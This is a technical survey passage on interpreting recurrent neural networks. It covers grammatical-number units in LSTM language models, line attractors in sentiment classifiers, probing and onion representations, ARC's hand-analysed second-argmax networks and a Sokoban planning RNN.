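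The gates need a signal for when to keep the subject's grammatical number and when to discard it. To find units that might provide this signal, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts from all the units how deeply nested each word is in its sentence. They made sure that depth did not simply follow the word's position. A few units had unusually large weights in this model. The activation of one of them, unit 1150, rose between the subject and its verb and fell sharply afterwards, even in sentences with a second verb in between.

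They then examined the weights that connect unit 1150 to the two number units, first multiplying every weight by the sending unit's largest activity to put the weights on a common scale, much as multiplying by σ does for readout weights. Compared with all the other incoming weights, those from unit 1150 to the forget gates were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the mean, and those to the input gates were 16 and 7 below it. When unit 1150's activity is high, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their stored values and ignore new input. Few other interpretations of single units have this much evidence. However, the other units with large weights showed no easily interpretable pattern, even though removing the whole group made agreement across an intervening noun less accurate.

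In the first row of the table, where no noun separates the subject from the verb, the network did well without either number unit, so it must also keep number somewhere else. The researchers trained a linear model to read the subject's number from all the other units at the subject, then tested it at later words. It worked well until the second noun, then gave the opposite answer because those units had switched to the number of the latest noun.

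Ten units in the second layer contributed noticeably to this short-range code. Each one reliably indicated whether the subject was singular or plural until another noun arrived. With all ten set to zero, the network was significantly less accurate on easy sentences than with random sets of ten set to zero. The network therefore stores the subject's number in two ways. Testing only easy sentences would suggest that the code is distributed, because no single unit matters for them, while two units would appear to hold the number if only hard sentences were tested.

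The choice of test sentences also matters outside these templates. On agreement examples taken from real text, fixing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while fixing the singular unit had no comparable effect. The researchers also found that the two units almost always stored the correct grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb form. They suggest that the short-range units sometimes override these two, so even a unit with a clear meaning and a strong effect may not determine the verb form by itself.

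### The same units in twenty Italian networks

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) checked whether a finding about two units in one network was a fluke of its training. They repeated the ablations on 20 Italian language models with the same design but different random starting weights. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units brought average accuracy across the models down to chance, and removing three was enough in every model. For gender, removing three units brought accuracy close to chance.

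Similar units appeared across the models, but they coded number differently. In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit held the subject's number steadily until the verb. In seven of those, the unit signalled both singular and plural, with opposite signs. In the others it signalled only one of the two, so describing it as "tracks number" would be only half right. When Lakretz and colleagues removed more units, the models predicted the singular verb most of the time, so singular seems to be the default, which the plural signal overrides.

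The most impressive part of this work is that its description of single units correctly predicted a failure on sentences that played no part in finding those units. If so few units can carry a number past other nouns, the network should fail when it has to carry two numbers at once. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", for example, the network has to match "loves" to "girl" while still keeping the number of "son" for "avoids". Lakretz and colleagues expected errors on the inner verb, because the outer subject would already occupy the long-range units. The network did worse than chance on that verb. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but stayed above chance.

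### Evidence from a network trained to classify

Karpathy's networks and the number-agreement networks were purely language models, and Radford's was a language model with a classifier added afterwards. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, instead trained a classifier on the agreement problem. Their 50-unit LSTM read a sentence up to its verb, and a logistic regression on the final state predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. They trained the word vectors, the LSTM and the logistic regression together on about 121,500 examples. The classifier was wrong on 0.83% of test sentences, but the error rate rose to 17.6% when four nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb.

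Linzen and colleagues followed the units' activity through constructed phrases such as "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". The next verb agrees with "toys" in the first phrase and with "boy" in the second. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* says they found cells that track number, but calls the evidence qualitative. So a recurrent classifier can develop readable units too, but the evidence in this case is closer to Karpathy's coloured passages than to the later ablations.

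Sentiment classifiers may be less likely to have single units with a readable meaning. A language model has to track many things besides sentiment, and Radford and colleagues expected most of their units to be irrelevant to it, so an L1 penalty made sense. In a network trained only to classify sentiment, far more units may carry it, as in the small Yelp classifier where almost every word changed almost every unit. The agreement task also requires the network to hold one fact unchanged while it reads other nouns, and gates let a single cell do this well. A review classifier mostly has to add up evidence, which it can do just as easily across many units.

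## When the pattern is readable and the units are not

Adding up evidence across many units works well only if the units make different errors. In the earlier example, each unit is a fifth of a standard deviation higher after positive reviews than after negative ones. Accuracy is 54% with one unit, 84% with the sum of 100 independent units, and 98% with the sum of 400. The difference between the class means grows in proportion to the number of units, n, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only with √n, so the means are 0.2√n standard deviations apart. With 400 units they are 4 standard deviations apart, which puts the cut-off 2 standard deviations from each mean.

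Now suppose that, among reviews of the same class, every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1. The gap becomes

0.2 √( n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) )

For 400 units this is 0.63 instead of 4, and accuracy falls to 62%. Adding units hardly helps, because averaging removes only the errors specific to each unit and leaves the errors they share. Accuracy is already 62% with 100 units and would stay below 63% however many were added.

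The harm from shared errors depends on whether the units respond to sentiment in the same direction. If half the units are higher after positive reviews and half are higher after negative ones, the best rule subtracts one half's total from the other's, which cancels the shared errors.

| Units used | Independent | Correlation 0.1, all lean the same way | Correlation 0.1, half lean each way |
|---|---|---|---|
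| Any one | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% | 85% |
| 400 | 98% | 62% | 98% |

Someone reading z-scored units one at a time couldn't tell these three networks apart. Every unit has the same heavily overlapping histograms, and z-scoring leaves the correlations as they were. Full whitening does respond to them. If we apply ZCA whitening to the 400 units, using the covariance within each class, the gap on each coordinate falls from 0.2 to 0.03 when all the units lean the same way. It rises slightly, to 0.21, when half lean each way. The whitened coordinates have uncorrelated errors, so the √n rule applies again, and 0.031 × √400 gives the same 0.63 as before. (The covariance has to come from within the classes, because the overall covariance also contains the difference between them.)

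### Evidence added up along a line

The units of trained sentiment classifiers are far from independent. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and a simpler gated design called the update gate RNN on Yelp reviews, IMDB reviews and the Stanford sentences. They plotted all the units of one LSTM over the first 150 tokens (roughly, words) of a positive and a negative review, and described the individual traces as inscrutable at a glance. But in a principal component analysis of an LSTM's states over 1,000 Yelp test reviews, the top two or three components explained about 90% of the variance. An untrained LSTM's states varied in many more directions. In a plot of the top two components, the trained network's state started near the middle and drifted towards one end during positive reviews and the other during negative ones.

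Something has to hold the state in place between informative words. To find out what, they looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input is zero. If F is the update, a fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, 0). They searched for such states by minimising

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

which is the average squared change per unit in one step, with N the number of units. Starting from many states the network had actually visited, they found about 500 points per network with q below 0.00000001.

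The sentiment networks had fixed points spread along a curve, called a line attractor, that pointed in nearly the same direction as the readout weights. When something pushes the network's state off the line, the state quickly returns to it, but it has no strong tendency to move along the line. Its position along the line can therefore store any balance of positive and negative evidence. A network with a single fixed point that attracted all nearby states would gradually forget a review once the informative words stopped, and one with two such points could remember only whether the review was positive or negative.

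The toy review classifier also has a short line attractor. The word "but" is its zero input, and repeating it barely changes the difference between the two units but quickly shrinks their sum. If the units start at 0.1 and −0.1, they are at 0.0997 and −0.0997 after one "but" and at 0.097 and −0.097 after ten in a row. If both start at 0.1, they are at 0.06 after one "but" and at 0.0006 after ten.

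To make the same kind of calculation for large networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised the update, replacing it near each fixed point with a linear rule:

Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_(t−1) + J_inp x_t

Here Δh is the state's displacement from the fixed point. The matrix J_rec holds the sensitivity of each unit's next value to each unit's current value, and J_inp holds its sensitivity to the input. Multiplying by J_rec only rescales certain displacements, called eigenvectors, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. In the toy classifier, near zero, λ is 1 for the difference and 0.6 for the sum. A displacement with eigenvalue λ shrinks to about 37% of its size in

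τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

steps, which is about two words when λ is 0.6. In the Yelp LSTM, τ was about 1,000 tokens for the slowest direction, about 100 for the next two, and less for all the others. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, a signal would keep 84% of its size in the slowest direction and 17% in the next two.

A word has a lasting effect only if it pushes the state in a slow direction. In the toy classifier, "wonderful" adds 1.0 to unit 1 and −0.8 to unit 2. This push is the sum of a difference part (0.9 and −0.9), which lasts, and a common part (0.1 and 0.1), which soon fades. In the trained networks, the opposite pushes from positive and negative words were clear along the slowest direction. This held all along the line, so a word counts for about the same anywhere in the review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks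 were simply counting positive and negative words.

The linear rule predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10%. Over a whole review these errors accumulate, and the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch did better, at only about 3% below the LSTM. Word counting is therefore a good account of most of what these networks do, though it can't explain how they might handle "not bad". The test accuracies suggest that there was often little else to explain. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order entirely, did about as well:

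| | Bag of words | Vanilla RNN | Update gate RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford sentences | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

The gated networks were about two points ahead on Yelp, but every recurrent network was behind on IMDB. The pattern was much the same in all four designs, except that the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp oscillated instead of settling.

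I don't think these results show that the single units are unreadable, because strong correlations between units can also make each one more informative. If three numbers account for 90% of the variance, a typical active unit is mostly a weighted sum of those three numbers, and a unit that depends mainly on the position along the line would be a fair guide to the label. The sentiment neuron may be an extreme case of such a unit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues judged the units from their traces, not from how well each one predicts sentiment. Their analysis does establish that the line gives a short and accurate description of the whole network, which no list of units had provided.

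### How the shape changes with the classes

With more than two classes, a single line isn't enough. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, repeated the analysis on LSTMs, GRUs and update gate RNNs with several kinds of label. They began with an invented language that has one "evidence" word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label for a text is the class whose evidence word occurs most often.

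With three classes, more than 97% of the variance in the hidden states lay in two dimensions, and the states filled an equilateral triangle with one corner for each class. An evidence word moved the state towards its class's corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral word barely moved it. The readout weights pointed at the corners, so the network chose the class whose corner was nearest. Networks trained on real news articles produced a less regular triangle, in which words like "football" pushed the state towards the "Sports" corner. With four classes of news, the states formed a tetrahedron. For N classes in the invented language, with N up to ten, more than 95% of the variance lay in N − 1 dimensions, which is the number of quantities that such a classifier has to track.

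Units are hard to assign to classes when the classes form a triangle. Suppose sports, business and politics are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre. A unit that follows the direction of the sports corner averages 1 for sports articles and −0.5 for each of the other two classes, so "sports unit" is a reasonable name. A unit that follows a direction 40 degrees from sports, towards business, averages 0.77 for sports, 0.17 for business and −0.94 for politics. Its histograms would show sports articles at the high end and politics articles even further from zero at the low end. Describing this unit in terms of one class would be misleading, although its direction in the triangle is simple.

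PCA whitening wouldn't find the corners either. If the three classes are equally common, an equilateral triangle has the same variance in every direction within its plane, so the direction of the first component depends on sampling noise. In a network with 200 units, full whitening would also give all 200 coordinates equal variance, even though only two describe the triangle and the other 198 accounted for less than 3% of the original variation.

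The shape was different when the classes had a natural order. A classifier predicting one to five stars on Yelp could have used four dimensions, but more than 98% of the variance was in two, which corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity. The word "horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. A unit that tracked intensity would have high values for both one-star and five-star reviews, so someone who compared only good reviews with bad ones would probably conclude that it carried no information.

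When a text can have several labels at once, the network has to track each label separately. Aitken and colleagues trained networks to detect admiration and approval in short texts, with all four combinations equally common. The networks used two dimensions, whereas a choice between two exclusive classes needs only one. In a matching artificial task, the states formed a square.

They could predict most of these shapes from the training data alone, by counting how often each word appeared with each class and working out how many dimensions the table of counts needed. This makes the findings more convincing because it explains the shapes. But the shape also depends on the training settings. A strong penalty on large weights could reduce the number of dimensions, and a weak one could increase it.

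All of this concerns tasks a network can solve by adding up evidence. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2020 follow-up by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, which found that a modifier word, such as "not" in "not good", sends the state into dimensions beyond the line. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* reports line attractors in RNNs trained to judge causes and effects. Each question had its own line, and the lines clustered mainly by which cause the question was about.

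### Two ways of reading the same network

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema tried both kinds of reading on a 15-unit GRU in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. The network processed arithmetic expressions with brackets, one symbol at a time, and returned the answer. Its output was a number instead of a class, but it used the same kind of linear readout.

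They wanted to know which of two strategies the network followed. The strategies differ, for example, just after the network has read the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately, so its current value is 2 − 3, or −1, and it has stored the 5 for later. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression, which at this point is 5 − 2 + 3, or 6. It must also store a "mode", which is whether to add or subtract the next number.

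Inspecting single units gave some clues. Two of the 15, units 1 and 12, changed sharply whenever the mode switched, but the output weights gave unit 12 almost no direct influence on the answer. A third unit seemed to respond to minus signs and do other things as well, and a fourth might have marked the part of the expression that a minus sign applied to. Hupkes and colleagues called this kind of study "an interesting puzzle" and found it hard to draw definite conclusions from it. If 15 units are this difficult, reading several hundred by eye looks hopeless unless some are unusually clear.

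They then trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the value that each strategy would hold at every step. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative total and at only 0.52 with the recursive value. Another probe identified the mode with 98% to 100% accuracy on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% on those with nine.

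These results favour the cumulative strategy, and because both probes were linear, the difference can't come from one probe being more powerful. However, the recursive value may be harder to read from any network whose state changes gradually, because it resets to zero at every opening bracket. The probes also showed where the cumulative description fails. They worked very well when the nested brackets came early in the expression but poorly when they came late. The totals they read out also changed a little at every symbol, although the true total stays constant between numbers.

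A probe can test only properties that someone has thought of. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, therefore considers probes useful mainly to researchers who already expect certain properties to matter for a task. A large probe may also learn to do the task itself, though linear probes like these are less prone to this. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) credits this concern to Hewitt and Liang.

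Even if a linear probe can read the running total, the total could be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which remains from earlier processing but which the rest of the network never uses. To test this, we could move the state along the probe's direction until the probe's reading rises by 3, and check whether the network's final answer also rises by 3.

A network can also use a piece of information at some steps and not at others. In *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks*, Horoi, Lajoie and Wolf (2019) trained a vanilla RNN with 200 tanh units to recognise handwritten digits from images fed in one row at a time, and it classified a little over 93% of test images correctly. After only four of the 28 rows, a two-dimensional map of the hidden states already showed clusters related to the digits, including one made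 up largely of sixes. But accuracy was poor when they stopped the network early and applied its readout. It was much higher when they fed in the same number of real rows, followed by blank rows up to the usual length.

So the state held information about the digit before the readout could use it, and the remaining steps made that information usable. A probe trained at the fourth row would find this information, but its direction wouldn't be the one that determines the final label. The network also lacked the stable memory that the review classifiers had. When Horoi and colleagues added blank rows after the complete image, accuracy fell sharply and then rose and fell in a repeating pattern.

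### A few units that trigger a switch

Sometimes studying the whole pattern leads back to single units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained RNNs to generate sequences rather than classify them. A hidden Markov model is a random process that switches between hidden states and produces visible symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Their simplest case had two states, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state produced the first of three symbols 99% of the time, and the other produced the third just as often.

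The network that Torre and colleagues studied most closely had 150 ReLU units and received only random numbers as input. It learned to produce sequences with the right statistics, staying with one symbol for a while and then switching to the other. They found only one fixed point, rather than the two we might expect, and the network always settled there when the random input was removed. With the input, the state travelled around a closed loop, moving slowly through two regions, one for each symbol, and quickly between them. Linearising around the fixed point had worked well for the review classifiers, but it offered limited insight here because the network's normal activity took place away from that point.

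They therefore examined the loop itself and looked for units whose behaviour changed near the exits from the slow regions. They found six, in two groups of three, and called them "kick neurons". Each group handled the crossing in one direction, and its units excited one another and inhibited the other group. Two larger groups, totalling about 70 units, accumulated the random input and pushed the kick neurons towards or away from their threshold.

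Torre and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current slow region, and so did removing the random input to the corresponding large group. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the other region. Intervening on units outside the large groups left switching normal. This is strong evidence that a few identifiable units have a specific function. But those units depend on a much larger group whose members act collectively, so a description of only the six kick neurons would omit what determines when they fire.

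A standardised plot of the hidden state would also show only part of what the kick neurons do. Before ReLU, their values are strongly negative in the slow regions, approach zero near the exits and become positive during a crossing. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so in the hidden state the units would seem inactive until they suddenly fired. Z-scoring can't restore the gradual approach, so we would have to record the values before ReLU to see it.

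### When neither a unit nor a direction is enough

In the review classifiers, a direction in the hidden state has a clear meaning even where no single unit does. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small GRUs in which directions lack a clear meaning too. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. During the repetition, each symbol a network produced became its next input.

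Csordás and colleagues tested whether the network stores each position in its own set of directions. They trained a rotation of the final state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from a different sequence. If the network does store positions separately, it should repeat the original sequence with only that position's symbol changed. They tested the same idea for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

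For the smallest networks, both versions failed almost completely. A third idea worked much better. It assumes that a symbol has the same direction at every position and that only its size depends on position. To replace a symbol, the researchers subtracted its direction from the state and added the new symbol's direction, both multiplied by a scale learned for that position.

| Units | Sequences repeated correctly | Own directions for each position | Own directions for each pair | Same directions, different sizes |
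|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last three columns give the success rate of each replacement method. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the scale's main settings instead of learning them, the last method reached only 21%, so the different sizes matter.

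They call this an onion representation, because the network recovers the symbols by peeling off one layer at a time. We can see how it works with a single invented unit and two symbols, A and B, which count as +1 and −1. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model in which each symbol is 0.4 times the size of the one before, so we can use the same factor. After three symbols, the unit's value is

x_1 + 0.4 x_2 + 0.16 x_3

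For the sequence A, B, B, this is 1 − 0.4 − 0.16, or 0.44. The later terms are too small to change the sign, so a positive value means the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second symbol is B. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also B. The network can do the subtraction because it receives each symbol back as input after producing it.

A standardised plot of this unit would show the first symbol clearly and almost nothing of the later ones. The table below assumes nine symbols, with A and B equally likely at each position.

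| Position | Size | Change in z-score if the symbol changes | Accuracy of the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.83 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.047 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 | 50.2% |

The unit's exact value determines all nine symbols, but someone inspecting the plot would conclude that it stores the first symbol, perhaps a little about the second, and otherwise only noise. A histogram with very narrow bins would reveal the fifth symbol, even though its AUC would be only 0.53, because the values for A and B fall into separate thin stripes that alternate across the unit's range.

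Full whitening wouldn't help either. A linear transformation scales large and small displacements in the same direction by the same factor, so it can't put the first and fifth symbols on separate axes. The same limit applies to linear probes. On the final states of the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time, and a more flexible probe with a hidden layer recovered it 4% of the time. A probe designed to peel off the layers recovered it 97% of the time. Poor results from ordinary probes therefore don't show that information is missing.

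The small networks seem to have done this because they had too few units. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 units can hold in fully separate directions, but reusing the same directions at different sizes requires only 30. In the 64-unit networks, the gates all closed gradually together over the sequence, so each new symbol was stored at a smaller size than the last. In the 1,024-unit network, different units' gates closed sharply at different positions, so each group of units kept what it had stored at its own position. The point at which a unit's gate closes in that network would show which position the unit belongs to, although identifying the symbol might still require the whole group.

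Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether such codes are useful in networks trained on more complex, real-world tasks. A classifier has less need for one in its final state, because it produces a single label and doesn't receive its own output as input. When they trained 64-unit GRUs on the same task without that feedback, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 89% of the time.

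## Small recurrent networks taken apart unit by unit

A network even smaller than those 64-unit GRUs has fewer units to study, but each may have to do more. The models in ARC's AlgZoo collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to understand one with 432 failed.

### The position of the second-largest number

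ARC has spent most of its time on the AlgZoo models that do a task called "2nd argmax". Each is a recurrent classifier that reads a sequence of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 2.0, 1.5, 0.7, the right answer is position 5. The network computes

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t)

s = W_o h_T

where ReLU is max(0, ·) and s has one score for each position. There are no constant offsets. With d units and n numbers, W_x has d weights, W_h has d² and W_o has nd. For 16 units and ten numbers, that makes 16 + 256 + 160 = 432.

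| Units | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 units) |

ARC rescales the units before reading them. For any positive number c, ReLU(cx) equals c times ReLU(x), so we can multiply all of a unit's inputs by c and divide its output by c without changing any score. ARC calls this standardising the model. Like z-scoring, it removes arbitrary differences of scale, but it uses the weights instead of recorded values and doesn't shift zero. It wouldn't work on a tanh network, because doubling a tanh unit's input doesn't double its output.

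### Two units that can be read completely

After rescaling, the two-unit network's input weights are 1 and −1. In ARC's handmade version, the other weights are simple too. Unit 1 receives the new number, minus its own previous value, plus unit 2's previous value. Unit 2 receives the negative of that. If the two numbers are 3 and 1, the units hold 3 and 0 after the first step, then 0 and 2 after the second. In general, unit 1 ends with the second number minus the first, and unit 2 ends with the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. The readout compares the two units and outputs the position of the smaller number.

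The trained weights have the same signs but less tidy values. To explain why they work, ARC divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

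ARC uses "explanation" to mean that calculation. It must estimate the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. This is stricter than any of the three senses of "interpretable", since someone could describe every unit correctly and still be unable to say how often the network is right.

ARC has two tests for such an estimate, and the practical one is whether it is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on the 16-unit network, because 10,000 random sequences would give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

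The test for "full understanding" adds up how surprising the facts used in the explanation are, in bits. The explanation passes if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. For the two-unit network, ARC counted 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights, four comparisons between a₀ and a₁, and two near-equalities worth 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly passes.

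Checking every region would take too long for a long sequence, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the sequence's length. For the four-unit network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

### Five of the sixteen units

With 16 units and ten numbers, ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden state instead. Units 2 and 4 turned out to receive almost nothing from the other 14, so ARC could work out what they compute from a handful of weights. Units 6, 7 and 1 build on these two. Rounding the weights to 0, 1 or −1 gives the following values for the example sequence:

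| Step | New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, or zero if none was positive. Unit 4 is above zero only when the new number sets a record, and its value is the margin over the old record. Unit 7 measures how far the new number falls short of the record. Units 6 and 1 do the same, but unit 6 leaves out the number one step before the new one, and unit 1 leaves out the number two steps before it.

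These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for the task. At step 5, unit 7 is at 0.5, so the new number, 1.5, is not the largest so far. Unit 6 is at zero, so only the number just before it is larger, and 1.5 must be the second-largest so far.

These descriptions of units are about as clear as any, but the usual inspection methods might not have produced them. None of the five quantities is one of the ten classes, so histograms split by class would reveal little about them. Z-scoring would also obscure unit 4, as it does other ReLU units that are usually zero.

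ARC's 22-unit handmade network uses all ten leave-one-out maximums, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to the handmade ones. Most of the 11 remaining units have denser connections. The formulas for the first five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more in units that build on others. Small errors can easily change the answer in this task because the second- and third-largest of ten random numbers differ by only 0.35 on average. ARC says that producing an estimate as good as sampling would be "a major research breakthrough".

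### One unit, two quantities

In the comments under ARC's post, one reader took a different approach and fitted a formula to the behaviour of units 1, 6, 7 and 8. Let M be the largest number so far, S the second-largest, and δ the number of steps since the largest appeared. The reader found that what unit n receives from the previous hidden state, before the new number is added, is approximately

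a_n(δ) M + b_n(δ) max(S, 0)

The coefficients a_n and b_n differ from unit to unit and change with δ. The fit has an R² of 0.992, so the typical error is about 9% of a standard deviation. On some subsets of the data, R² is closer to 0.95, and the typical error is about 22% of a standard deviation.

ARC's formulas suggest where this pattern comes from. With rounded weights, three of the four units receive either M or S, depending on δ:

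| When the largest number appeared | Unit 7 receives | Unit 6 receives | Unit 1 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the latest step | M | S | M |
| One step earlier | M | M | S |
| Before that | M | M | M |

In the example, the largest number so far is 2.0 after both step 4 and step 5, but unit 6 receives 1.2 from the hidden state after step 4 and 2.0 after step 5. The label "the largest number so far" would therefore be wrong after step 4, and "the second-largest" would be wrong after step 5. A correct description must include both quantities and the timing.

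A fitted coefficient can also lie between these extremes, so that a unit blends M and S at once. A unit that receives 0.6M + 0.4S gets 1.6 when M is 2 and S is 1, but also when M is 1.8 and S is 1.3, so we can't recover either number from its value alone. If a second unit receives 0.9M − 0.2S, it gets 1.6 in the first case and 1.36 in the second, and the two units together determine both numbers. The reader's formula therefore describes single units precisely, but it doesn't give each unit a meaning of its own.

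The reader said they only partly understood how the weights produce these coefficients and hadn't looked at large parts of the network, including about ten other units. They also didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. That is a serious gap, because the classifier has to report that position, and M and S are only the values it has to compare.

Keane, a second reader, found that almost every ablation badly damaged the network's accuracy. Unlike the large LSTM that tracked grammatical number, the 16-unit network seems to have no spare units, so a reader can't ignore most of them. Keane sorted the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", with a few special cases. He agreed with ARC that unit 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum.

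Keane, however, explains the position using the whole hidden state. As the network reads more numbers, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and the readout converts the state's angle on that spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, helps the network tell whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane called the description of the circuit lengthy and admitted to some hand-waving. ARC replied by asking for a version that deduces the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

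### Networks trained to have few connections

The five units that ARC could read have few strong connections, so one way to get more readable units is to train networks to have fewer connections. An L1 penalty on the weights is the standard method, but it also penalises large weights that the network needs. A penalty that rises steeply just above zero and then stays nearly flat makes the number of connections matter more than their size. After training, we can delete every weight whose removal leaves the output correct on many thousands of test inputs, along with any units that no longer affect the output. On simple logic problems, this can remove over 90% of the weights.

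What remains can be simple enough to write as a few lines of code. A network trained in this way to repeat −1, −1, 1 forever might be expected to need three units, one for each step of the loop. Two are enough:

| Step of the loop | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At each step, the new value of A is 1 if A and B were equal and −1 if they weren't. The new value of B is the opposite of A's old value. B always matches the output, and A is low only at the second step, so we can state exactly what each unit does and why.

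But an ordinary tanh or ReLU unit cannot implement the first rule, because its output never falls as its weighted sum rises. Testing whether two inputs are equal requires a high output at both ends of the range and a low one in the middle, or the reverse. These networks therefore need a special activation function that can rise and fall, which moves some of the complexity from the connections into the units and makes the networks unlike the RNNs people normally train. The method also requires long training, because the connections may thin out only long after the network learns to answer correctly.

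Reading units one at a time works less well on a harder task, in which the network has to combine two inputs using one of four logical rules and move to the next rule whenever a third input signals a change. After pruning, one unit cycles through low, zero, high and zero as the rule changes, while another cycles through high, high, low and low. Neither unit identifies the rule by itself. When the first is at zero, for instance, the rule could be the second or the fourth, and the other unit's value shows which. The part of the network that applies the rule contains units with six inputs each and is still hard to follow.

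Training failed altogether on a more complicated task, imitating a miniature computer processor. These results don't measure how much accuracy a review classifier would lose under the same constraints. It might lose a lot, because a classifier that learns from thousands of different words may have no equally short set of rules to find.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger RNN that turned out to be easier to read in one important respect. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. It has 1.29 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the 16-unit network. It is an agent trained on rewards rather than a classifier trained on labelled examples, but it also chooses from a fixed list at each step, in this case of four moves.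 An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that probes and sparse autoencoders weren't enough to fully explain how the network works.

The network has three LSTM layers, and it runs them three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a grid with one value for every square of the 10-by-10 board. That makes 9,600 units, but the units in a channel share weights, so Taufeeque and colleagues could look for one meaning per channel and read the location from the grid. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found a pattern in all but 21.

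The most important channels are the 59 "path channels", which hold the network's plan. A strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Short-term channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels hold later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second crossing in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first crossing.

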